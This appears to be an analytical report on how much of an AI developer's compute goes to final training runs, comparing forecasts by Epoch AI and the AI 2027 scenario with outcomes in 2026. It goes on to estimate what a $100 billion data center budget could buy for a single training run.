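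In Whitfill and Wu's second model, the size of useful experiments grows with the size of the final run. A bigger budget then pays for both a bigger run and bigger experiments, and the run's share of the budget stays the same.

Better small experiments could reduce this cost. Lourie and colleagues at Meta and New York University found that small models can predict the behavior of larger ones, but only after very careful tuning of settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. They saw no pattern when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, and found an accurate one only when they tried 256. Their smallest models each took less than an hour to train on one GPU, so training even 256 of them is cheap. But their largest model had only 268 million parameters, and small errors grew when they extrapolated to larger sizes.

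New kinds of models need more experiments than familiar ones. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the training logs of Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. The final training of all its parts took less than 4% of the compute, while designing and tuning them took 71%. For the fairly standard language model inside Moshi, the whole project used about 6.5 times as much compute as the final run, so the run's share was 15%. For the main speech model, which was much more novel, the ratio was about 40 and the share 2.5%. Much of this compute may have gone to learning how to build something new, and that amount wouldn't grow in proportion if Kyutai trained a larger version.

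Final runs took 18% of the 8.34 million GPU-hours spent on Olmo 3. The largest run, counting both pre-training and post-training of the bigger reasoning model, took about 1.22 million, or 15%. Final runs made up about 32% of the GPU-hours in pre-training but less than 9% in every stage of post-training. The same team had earlier found a share of about 50% for simpler models, and it attributes the drop to the larger number of stages, each of which needs its own experiments. Another reason, according to *Olmo 3*, is that developers understand reinforcement learning less well than pre-training and have to find good settings by trial and error.

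Experiments also reduce the risk that an expensive run will fail. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast quoted by Transformer that before a large run you "want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing". Failures are common enough to be worth guarding against. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14% of Moshi's compute, and the Olmo team lost at least one day of its roughly five-day final reinforcement learning run to instability.

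But tests that insure against a failed run are worth no more than the loss they prevent. If GPT-4.5's $400 million run had a 50% chance of failing without tests, preventing that failure would have saved $200 million of computing on average. A failure would also have delayed the model, but OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was about $300 million a month, so a four-month delay would have cost $1.2 billion even if it had stopped all sales, which it wouldn't have. Insurance can therefore account for only a small part of the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on other research compute.

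Some of what developers count as research may be part of making the final model. The Olmo team used a separate supercomputer to generate data for post-training. Morrison and colleagues' figures imply that this took about 2.0 gigawatt-hours of electricity, slightly more than all the final runs together. The final runs took 16% of the project's total energy, or 32% if data generation is included with them. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much inference the large companies use for research. If $500 million of OpenAI's 2024 spending went to generating data for released models, counting it would raise the final runs' share from 10% to 20%.

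## Shares assumed in projections of training compute for 2030

To predict the largest training run of 2030, a forecaster has to assume, explicitly or implicitly, what share of the world's AI computing one developer will use for one model. In projections for the late 2020s, that share ranges from about 4% to 40%. The largest known runs of 2024 to 2026 used 1 to 2%.

### How a run can outgrow the world's chips

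The size of a run in FLOP is the product of five factors:

run size = world computing speed × developer's share × run's share of the developer's chips × utilization × length

World computing speed is the combined rated speed of all AI chips in operation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts it at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and reports that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that 12 to 16 million of these were running. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that growth has since slowed to 2.6-fold in a year.

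If runs grow fivefold in a year while the world's chips grow 2.6-fold, the other four factors combined have to rise 1.9-fold. Utilization is already too high to contribute much, and a developer can gain only once from switching to 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles its chips' speed. The rest has to come from longer runs or a larger share of the world's chips, and both have limits.

GPT-4.5's training cluster of roughly 63,000 H100s was 1 to 2% of the world's AI compute in mid-2024, and the 200,000 H100s used to train Grok 4 were about 2% in the spring of 2025. If 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 and the total kept growing 2.6-fold a year, there were about 26 million by mid-2026. GPT-6 Astra's cluster, equal to some 250,000 H100s, would have been about 1% of that total.

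### Epoch AI's 26 percent

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year, which would bring them to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. It concluded that they probably could, and that the supply of electricity would be the first constraint. To find the largest run that a given supply of power or chips would allow, it needed a share, which it estimated in two steps:

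1. The best-equipped company has 33% of the world's AI chips (range: 20 to 50%). This was Google's estimated share at the start of 2024.
2. The company puts 80% of its chips into training.

Multiplying the two shares gives 26%, with a range of 16% to 40%. US data centers would have about 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030, so the largest run could draw about 8 gigawatts at the 26% share.

The 80% comes from the argument that a developer should spend about as much compute on training a model as on running it. Suppose training takes 1 unit of compute in 2029 and grows fourfold to 4 units in 2030. Running the 2029 models during 2030 takes 1 unit, so training takes 4 of the 5 units used that year, or 80%. If training compute only doubled, its share would be 67%, and if it didn't grow at all, 50%.

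Both steps probably make the share too high. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but DeepMind used a little under half of Google's running chips, or about 12% of the world total. The second step counts all training compute as part of one run and leaves none for experiments. If DeepMind used a quarter of its chips for one run, that run would use about 3% of the world's AI compute.

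One argument for the 80% is that, as Epoch AI points out, a developer can use a new cluster for training first and move it to serving customers later. xAI came close to this with Grok 4, but it had few users to serve. GPT-6 Astra's cluster probably had only about 7% of OpenAI's chips in mid-2026.

### Shares implied by extrapolated trends

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, extends the growth of training compute, 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, rather than starting from an assumed share. It projects that the largest runs of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025. According to a footnote, the starting point is an individual frontier run that used about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity while it lasted, when that capacity was growing 2.3-fold a year.

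If the world's capacity grows 2.3-fold a year, it will be 64 times as large after the five years to 2030. A run 1,000 times as large would then need about 16 times the share of that capacity, or 39%, if it lasted no longer and used its chips no more efficiently. A run twice as long would need 20%.

The electricity forecasts imply a similar share. Epoch AI expects the largest training run to need about 10 gigawatts in 2030, and all AI data centers to use 1.2% of the world's electricity, or 36 gigawatts on average. The largest run would take more than a quarter of that power.

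The hardware for such a run would cost about $200 billion to buy, so the amortized cost of a six-month run would be about $25 billion.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches the same $200 billion in its median scenario. It was meant to help regulators by predicting how many models would exceed a given number of FLOP. It first projects the largest run, then adds smaller ones according to how training compute was distributed among notable models from 2010 to 2024. Together, all of a year's notable models use about five times as much compute as the largest one.

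As a check, the team calculated how much power all those runs would need if their chips ran year-round. For 2030, they would need about 50 gigawatts, half of the 100 gigawatts the team expected AI data centers to have worldwide. The largest run would account for a fifth of those 50 gigawatts, or 10% of the world's AI chip-hours for the year. In the median case it would last about six months, so it would use about 20% of the chips during that time.

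In an earlier version of the median scenario, the largest cluster cost $300 billion. The team cut the figure to $200 billion because the total power demand looked too high.

Another forecast from the same spring, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), starts from the total stock of AI compute and divides the part used for training among models according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. It predicts that 45 to 148 models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028. Each year about 7 models come within a factor of three of the largest at the time, about 15 within a factor of ten, and 21 or 22 within a factor of thirty. If these counts are taken as relative to the year's largest model, that model uses between 10 and 26% of the compute used for all the models counted. The one-fifth share in Epoch AI's calculation is within that range.

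These shares cover only training compute, and the two forecasts count only the runs that produce models, so a developer's experiments have to use the remaining compute. In Epoch AI's median scenario, half of the world's AI compute goes to these final runs in 2030, leaving the other half for all experiments and for serving all users.

Final runs seem to take far less than that today. If the five leading developers use 45% of the world's AI compute, half of it for research, and final runs take 10 to 20% of the research part, then final runs use 2 to 5% of the world total. The 2030 scenario puts all notable runs of 2026 at about 1 gigawatt, or 3% of the roughly 30 gigawatts the world had then. It therefore starts from a realistic share, but that share grows about fifteenfold in four years.

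### The leading company in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI systems take over most AI research during 2027. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, supplied its figures for computing. The forecast ends in December 2027, but it's the most detailed of these projections about what a developer does with its chips. Dean divides the compute of an imaginary leading company, modeled on OpenAI, like this:

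| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AIs that do research | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving outside customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring other AIs | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Experiments take a growing share of the computing in 2027 because the AIs supply plenty of research labor but don't have enough computing to test their ideas. The share used to run the AI researchers stays at 5 to 10%, since additional researchers would have no computing for their experiments. The company does no large pre-training runs in 2027. It keeps improving the model it trained in 2026, mostly with reinforcement learning.

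Dean also lists the training runs, with each company's share of world compute and each run's share of its company's compute. The last column is the product of the two shares.

| Model | Training period | Company's share of world | Run's share of company | Run's share of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 – May 2025 | 6% | 40% | 2.4% |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 – February 2026 | 9% | 40% | 3.6% |
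| Agent-2 | April 2026 – March 2027 | 14% | 36% | 5.0% |
| Agent-3 | March – August 2027 | 16% | 24% | 3.8% |
| Agent-4 | August – December 2027 | 18% | 20% | 3.6% |

The run's share of world compute is much smaller than Epoch AI's 26%, mainly because Dean sets aside compute for data generation, experiments and users. Agent-3 and Agent-4 come from training Agent-2 further. If all three count as one run, it uses 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, twice as much as Agent-2 alone.

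Dean calls the division of compute by use "a best guess not an informed forecast", and the 40% it assigns to training in 2024 looks too high. Dean bases that figure on a pre-training run that used 100,000 H100s for four months and reinforcement learning that used 100,000 for two and a half months. Together, the two jobs used an average of 54,000 H100s over the year. Dean estimates that OpenAI had an average of 250,000, so the two jobs account for 22% of its compute, about half the share in the table.

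Dean estimates that experiments, data generation and running automated AI researchers took 25% of compute in 2024, and projects that they will take 63% in late 2027. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI was already spending about two-thirds of its compute on research outside the final training runs in 2024, without automated researchers. The final runs took about 7% of its compute spending that year.

### What happened in 2026

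Dean's forecasts of the totals have held up well:

| | Dean's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| Growth of world AI compute in 2026 | 2.2-fold | 2.6-fold over the latest year measured |
| World spending on AI data centers, 2026 | $600 billion | Close to $1 trillion a year |
| Leading company's compute bill, 2026 | $30–40 billion | About $50 billion expected at OpenAI |
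| Leading company's average compute, 2026 | 4 million H100-equivalents | About 3.7 million, if OpenAI's fleet quadruples |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $50 billion by the end of 2026 | Nearly $45 billion at Anthropic by May |
| Largest run finished by September 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.2–1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra |

Dean expected xAI to spend about $30 billion on AI servers in 2025, but SpaceX reports only $12.7 billion of capital spending on its whole AI business that year.

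The large error is in the bottom row. Agent-1 was due to finish in February 2026 with at least three times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. Agent-1's figures imply about 650,000 H100-equivalents running for eight months, while OpenAI used about 250,000 for Astra, probably for two to five months. OpenAI was about as large as the company Dean imagined, but its run was much smaller because it used about 7% of its chips, where Dean expected 40%.

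OpenAI may have generated some of Astra's rollouts elsewhere, and another developer may have done a larger run without disclosing it, but neither possibility is likely to bring the largest run up to Agent-1's training compute. At 40% utilization, even Anthropic's whole Indiana campus would need about 250 days to match it.

### How long a run can last

The training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Longer runs account for roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer that waits can start with better methods and chips.

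Suppose the release date is fixed and the developer chooses when to start. An earlier start gives the run more time but commits it to older technology. If T is the length in years and g is the yearly rate of progress, the run's effective compute is:

effective compute = constant × T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1 ÷ g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar:

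g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40

T = 1 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

Given the uncertainty in both rates, the limit is between 6.1 and 14.2 months. If the trend continues, training runs will reach it around May 2027, with a 90% range of August 2025 to September 2029.

Developers may have good reason to stop training well before 8.6 months. By the same formula, a 100-day run reaches 71% of the maximum effective compute. Extending it to 8.6 months takes 2.6 times as many chip-hours but gives only 41% more effective compute. Epoch AI also mentions reports that frontier training runs had settled at around two months.

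The formula assumes that a developer can't improve a run once it has started. In practice, the developer can add new chips midway, as Epoch AI notes, and it can use newer methods in post-training. Both make long runs more attractive.

Faster research makes long training runs less attractive. In AI 2027, Agent-2's run lasts about a year, longer than the central limit on run length, even though AI research is going four times as fast as normal by early 2027. If algorithms then improved as much in three months as they now do in a year, the best run length would be about two and a half months.

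### How far the leaders' share can rise

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025, that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20%, and that the five leading developers together used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video models, robotics, biology and other uses.

The percentage depends on whether it is measured in power or computing capacity. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts were only about 6% of the roughly 30 gigawatts of AI data centers that Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts at the start of 2026. OpenAI probably has newer and more efficient chips than average, so its share of computing capacity would be higher.

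The leading companies can grow faster than the world's total compute by taking a larger share of it, but they could reach the limit quickly. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that together have 20% of the world's compute quadruple their capacity every year while the total triples. Their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, they can grow only as fast as the world's chip supply. For their capacity to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion.

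One developer's ceiling is lower than the group's. If five equal developers held 80% of the world's compute, each would have 16%, and a run that used half of one developer's chips would use 8%. Dean expects a less equal split by the end of 2027, with OpenAI holding 20% of the world's compute, Google's AI lab 16%, xAI 12%, Anthropic 11% and Meta's lab 6%. That would require Google to give its lab 90% of its AI compute and Meta to give its lab 80%, compared with roughly half at each company at the end of 2025.

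A single company has more room to raise the share. GPT-6 Astra used 7% of OpenAI's chips, so the share could double every year for three years and reach 56%. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates more cautiously that a developer could keep increasing its runs fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of its compute, even if longer construction times slow the growth of the total.

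Serving customers will compete with training for chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts growth in demand for tokens at about tenfold a year, and growth in the world's capacity to produce them at a fixed model size at 3.4-fold. Developers can serve smaller and more efficient models, so demand for chips will grow more slowly than demand for tokens. But a company that is turning away paying customers will find it hard to give half its chips to one training run.

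Whether a run stays at one site also matters, at least for pre-training. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. If the largest run stays at one site and doesn't get longer, its training compute can't grow fivefold a year for long, even if it uses the whole site.

### What a wrong share does to a date

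An error in the assumed share moves the date at which runs reach a given size. The shift depends on how fast runs are growing:

shift in years = ln(error) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

If training runs grow fivefold a year and the true share is a tenth of the assumed one, the projected date shifts by ln 10 ÷ ln 5 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months.

| Yearly growth of runs | Share wrong by a factor of 2 | Share wrong by a factor of 10 |
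|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 5 months | 17 months |
| 4-fold | 6 months | 20 months |
| 2.6-fold | 9 months | 29 months |
| 1.25-fold | 3 years | 10 years |

The error matters most once runs stop getting longer and stop taking a larger share, because they then grow only as fast as the world's chip supply. Europe 2031 projects that growth to slow from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because the machines that print the most advanced chips are scarce. It says the AI Futures Project's next forecast will also show slower growth than Dean's.

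The formula applies fully only to projections like Dean's, which calculate a run's size from a share of the world's compute. When forecasters extend the trend in run sizes, as Epoch AI did, a wrong share affects their estimate of how soon the trend will reach a limit, but not the predicted size.

That is why the assumed 26% share has caused little error in the projection so far. Epoch AI's trend of fourfold annual growth from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 gives 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. GPT-6 Astra would have used about that much in a 90-day run at 40% utilization, with about 1% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI overestimated the share, but it also underestimated the supply. It expected US data centers to have 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030, but they already had about 21 gigawatts at the start of 2026 if the United States had 70% of the world's capacity.

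A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would be 250 times as large as Astra's. If the world's AI compute grows 2.3-fold a year, it will grow 28-fold in four years. A run lasting six months instead of three would then need about 4.5 times Astra's share of that compute, or 4.5%. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would lower this to a little over 2%. If the world's compute grows only 1.8-fold a year, a six-month run would need about 12% without that switch, roughly OpenAI's entire share at the end of 2025.

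## Following a $100 billion budget down to one training run

Alphabet and Meta each plan well over $100 billion of capital spending in 2026, so $100 billion is now a plausible yearly budget for one large technology company. Suppose an AI developer spends that much on its own data centers, evenly over the year, and has no other business that needs the chips. Its largest training run would cost a little under $1 billion if it divided its computing roughly as OpenAI and Anthropic do, or a little over $9 billion if it used every chip for a single six-month run.

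### What the money buys

Developers usually describe a data center's size by its IT power, the electricity its computing equipment can draw. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains its database of large sites, assumes a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings, and power and cooling equipment. At those prices, $100 billion buys 2.6 gigawatts, with $68 billion going to servers and networks and $32 billion to everything else.

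The same institute also gives costs of $30 billion and $44 billion per gigawatt, mainly because it measures power in two ways. The $30 billion is per gigawatt of the site's total power draw, including cooling. The $44 billion, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), is per gigawatt of server power alone.

Estimates for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips are higher. In *Tracking Trillions*, an analysis for Goldman Sachs, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) assume $80,500 per GPU including its share of the server, $15 million per megawatt of data center, and $2,500 per kilowatt of new power supply. Each GPU needs 3,000 watts. The chairman of Foxconn, which assembles servers, expects a gigawatt to hold up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

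| Estimate | Cost per gigawatt | Share for computing equipment | Gigawatts for $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | $38 billion | 68% | 2.6 |
| Lee and Greenbaum | $45–48 billion | 56–60% | 2.1–2.2 |
| Foxconn | up to $47 billion | 69% | 2.1 |

A more expensive gigawatt isn't necessarily a worse deal, because newer chips do more computation with the same power.

Power equipment would take about $15 billion of the $100 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an article about a report by the research firm Bernstein, puts generators and turbines at about 6% of total spending, transformers at 5%, and the systems that bridge short power cuts at 4%.

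Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that SpaceX's second Memphis site cost $35.8 billion and has the computing power of 1.11 million H100s. That power comes from about 440,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. At that recent price per GPU, $100 billion buys 1.23 million GPUs, or 3.1 million H100-equivalents. If a rack of 72 GPUs costs $3 million, the racks take about $51 billion of the spending on computing equipment, which leaves some $17 billion for networks and other hardware.

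### Chips that arrive late in the year

Epoch AI assumes that about three months pass between the sale of a chip and its first use. A developer that buys chips steadily from January to December would therefore have none of them running before April and only three-quarters of them running at the end of the year. That year, the chips would supply 28% of the chip-hours they could supply if all of them ran for a full year.

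Buildings take longer. Among the sites Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Part of this year's budget therefore pays for buildings that will hold next year's chips. A developer that is growing quickly may spend more than $32 billion on buildings and have less left for chips.

Delays are common too. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be complete by September 2027, but it now expects completion in the second quarter of 2028.

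It is easiest to calculate a run's cost over the first full year in which all the new chips are running. Lee and Greenbaum give four to six years as the usual estimate of a chip's useful life, and about 20 years for a building. With four years for all the computing equipment and 20 for the rest, the amortized cost of a year's use is:

$68.4 billion ÷ 4 + $31.6 billion ÷ 20 ≈ $18.7 billion

The remaining $81.3 billion pays for later years. Foxconn's estimate supports the four-year life. It puts hardware depreciation at $7.8 billion a year per gigawatt, six times the electricity bill of $1.3 billion. At that rate, the racks would be written off in a little over four years.

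A growing developer would also have chips from earlier years. If its capital spending had risen 70% a year, the amortized cost of using its whole fleet during the calendar year would be about $28 billion. All the costs below would then be about 50% higher, if the run used the same share of the larger fleet.

### Three ways to use the chips

In the first scenario, "observed shares", half of the year's computing goes to research, and a tenth of that goes to the largest run. The developer uses a fifth of its chips for three months, so the run gets 5% of the year's chip-hours. That share is near the top of the likely range for OpenAI and Anthropic, though xAI's was higher.

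In "balanced spending", training and serving each get half of the computing, as they would if the two could be traded off one for one. The final run takes half of the research compute, using all the research chips for six months, and experiments use them for the other six.

"Every chip" is an extreme case in which the developer uses its whole fleet on one training run for six months, serving no users and doing no experiments.

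| | Observed shares | Balanced spending | Every chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the fleet in the run | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Length of the run | 3 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Share of the year's chip-hours | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| GPUs | 250,000 | 610,000 | 1.23 million |
| H100-equivalents | 0.62 million | 1.55 million | 3.1 million |
| Amortized cost | $0.9 billion | $4.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
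| Share of the $100 billion | 0.9% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| FLOP | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 9.7 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁸ |

The FLOP figures assume 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. For observed shares, the calculation is:

620,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 7.9 million seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁷

That is about four times the estimate for Grok 4, and it uses less than 1% of the budget. Under observed shares, serving users takes $9.3 billion of the $18.7 billion of computing used in the year, and research other than the largest run takes $8.4 billion.

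At a company like Google or Meta, recommendation systems, search or cloud customers might use half of the chips. That would halve the amounts for observed shares and balanced spending. The "every chip" amount would stay the same, because it also includes the chips used by those businesses.

The table leaves out electricity. At Foxconn's price, electricity would add about $1.7 billion to the every-chip run. The assumptions in Epoch AI's model of data center costs imply less than half of that, partly because they have the equipment drawing 71% of its maximum power on average.

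### A $100 billion cluster and a $100 billion run

Developers may soon be able to connect $100 billion worth of data centers into one training cluster. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects that the site will have cost $85.7 billion when it is complete in 2028. It would have 4.5 million H100-equivalents, more than the 3.1 million in the every-chip scenario, because Microsoft will fill much of it with newer chips. The plan is close to the historical trend. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading cluster grew 1.9-fold a year, and projected that it would reach $200 billion by June 2030. On that trend, the leading cluster would have about $55 billion of hardware in mid-2028, slightly less than the projected cost of the Wisconsin site's computing equipment.

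Even if every chip bought with the $100 billion worked on one model for its whole four-year life, the run would use only about $75 billion of the budget, because the buildings would last another 16 years. Epoch AI's central estimate of the longest worthwhile run is 8.6 months. A run of that length on every chip would cost $13.4 billion.

For a six-month run to use up $100 billion, the developer would need a fleet that cost almost $1.1 trillion. That is more than the world's yearly capital spending on AI, which Lee and Greenbaum put at $765 billion for 2026 and Epoch AI at close to $1 trillion.

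The run costs more for a developer that rents, because $100 billion of rent pays for only one year of computing. At $1.50 per H100-equivalent hour, the developer could rent 7.6 million H100-equivalents for the whole year. The same three shares of the year's chip-hours would cost $5 billion, $25 billion and $50 billion. The run therefore costs more than five times as much if "a $100 billion budget" means rent rather than purchases.

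### What the largest sites can do today

The largest operating site by power is Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts it at 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946. The $100 billion fleet needs about 2,600 megawatts. Such site estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the ranking of the top sites is less certain than the fact that each is much smaller than the fleet.

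| Site | H100-equivalents in mid-2026 | Cost so far | When complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.11 million | $35.8 billion | 1.82 million in early 2027, $58.0 billion |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 0.77 million | $24.1 billion | Already complete |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 0.45 million | $14.0 billion | 4.53 million in 2028, $85.7 billion |

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* gives the figures for Atlanta, which doubled in size in June 2026. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates that the site could do 23 such runs a month before the expansion. The method used for the three scenarios gives 19 runs a month for the same site, assuming 40% utilization and Epoch AI's estimate of about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. The two results are close enough to suggest that the scenarios' FLOP figures are reasonable, and perhaps slightly low.

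Today's Atlanta site could do the observed-shares run in 74 days. Even Colossus 2, which has more computing capacity, would need 255 days for the balanced run, just inside the 8.6-month limit, and about 510 days for the every-chip run, which is well over it. These times assume that the whole site is training one model, but Colossus 2 currently has at least three users, including Anthropic and the code-editor company Cursor.

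### Why the chips end up in several places

Power is the main reason. In 2024 the head of NextEra, the largest US electric utility, said that some places could readily support one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes several obstacles. A request to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid takes over 55 months to process. Utilities hesitate to build power lines for one customer that might go bankrupt or need less electricity than it expected. A sudden change in a very large customer's demand can also destabilize the grid.

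Finding a few hundred megawatts in each of many places is often easier than finding all the power in one place. Power companies build enough capacity for the hours of highest demand, so some plants stand idle for most of the year. Epoch AI found 23 gas plants in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity each, though it doubts these particular plants would be available.

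Microsoft gives a similar explanation for building its two Fairwater sites roughly 700 miles apart. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the company spread the project over several regions to secure enough power, and Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* also cites land.

Google's chips are even more spread out. Epoch AI's data list 14 Google campuses with AI chips in operation by the end of June 2026, the largest with about 310,000 H100-equivalents. The observed-shares run would fit inside Colossus 2, but Google would need at least three of its listed campuses to do the same run.

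The fleet also contains several generations of chips. Nvidia releases a new design every year, and a developer that waited to buy everything at once would lose months of computing. Colossus 2 opened with about 110,000 GB200s in October 2025. SpaceX added 110,000 of the newer GB300s by April 2026 and another 220,000 by June. The newest chips often need a new building. Lee and Greenbaum report that some data centers designed less than two years ago may lack the power and cooling for the next generation.

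### Training across sites

To divide pre-training among several sites, a developer can give each one a copy of the model and a different part of the training text. Each site works out how its copy should change, and the sites combine their results before the next step. Epoch AI tested this idea on paper with an extreme case, a 10-gigawatt run at all 23 gas plants:

1. The model trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, in batches of 1.1 billion. That makes 1.8 million steps.
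2. To finish in 100 days, the sites have just under five seconds for each step.
3. Exchanging results should take at most a quarter of a second, so that it lengthens the run by no more than 5%.
4. A signal needs only 0.024 seconds to travel the network's 4,800 kilometers of cable. Most of the quarter-second goes on sending the data, even at 6 million gigabits per second.

The network would cost about $410 million, or 0.4% of a $100 billion budget, although it would serve a cluster several times larger than $100 billion could buy. A run at 30% utilization would reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The network's share of the budget is too small to be a reason to keep a run at one site. Getting permits for cables across many states and doing the extra engineering would be harder than paying for the network, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer one large campus wherever they can get the power.

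Sites can also exchange results less often. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google method in which groups of chips train separate copies of the model and merge them piece by piece in the background. Google used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In other tests, models trained this way scored 64.1% on average, against 64.4% with conventional training. The method also worked when a single run combined two generations of Google's TPUs that ran at different speeds. Leading models are far larger than 12 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well these results would hold for them.

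The same method also addresses chip failures, another obstacle to giant runs. In conventional training, all the chips finish each step together, so one failure can halt the whole cluster. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million has a failure every 26 seconds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates how much of the cluster's time goes to useful work. In the simulation, a cluster running as a single group can drop its failed chips and continue after a pause. If the cluster is split into separate groups, they don't have to wait for one another.

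| Chips | One group | Eight groups | Closest scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 80% | 96% | Observed shares |
| 600,000 | 69% | 94% | Balanced spending |
| 1.2 million | 58% | 88% | Every chip |

If the assumed 40% utilization doesn't already allow for failures, the run using every chip would perform 1.1 × 10²⁸ operations with the chips in one group, or 1.7 × 10²⁸ with them split into eight, instead of 1.9 × 10²⁸. The failure rate is an assumption, and the team's real experiments used only thousands of chips. With more reliable chips, both the losses and the advantage of separate groups would be smaller.

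The capacity of one site no longer strictly limits the size of a run. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses. Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread across sites. But connecting sites doesn't add chips or power, so a developer that connects all of its sites for one run still has to take that capacity away from users and experiments.

### The input that matters most

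The table starts from observed shares and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Cost of the run | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.9 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁷ |
| Computing equipment lasts six years | $0.6 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁷ |
| Computing equipment lasts three years | $1.2 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁷ |
| Other businesses use half of the chips | $0.5 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Research takes 73% of computing, as Anthropic's accounts suggest | $1.4 billion | 2.8 × 10²⁷ |
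| Utilization is 15%, as in a run with much reinforcement learning | $0.9 billion | 0.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Computing costs as little as at the completed Wisconsin site | $0.9 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁷ |
| The run takes half of research compute | $4.7 billion | 9.7 × 10²⁷ |

The run's cost depends most on its share of research compute. Raising that share from 10% to 50% makes the run five times as expensive, while each of the other changes either less than doubles the cost or cuts it by at most half. Utilization and chip prices affect the FLOP count, so two runs that cost the same can differ several-fold in size.
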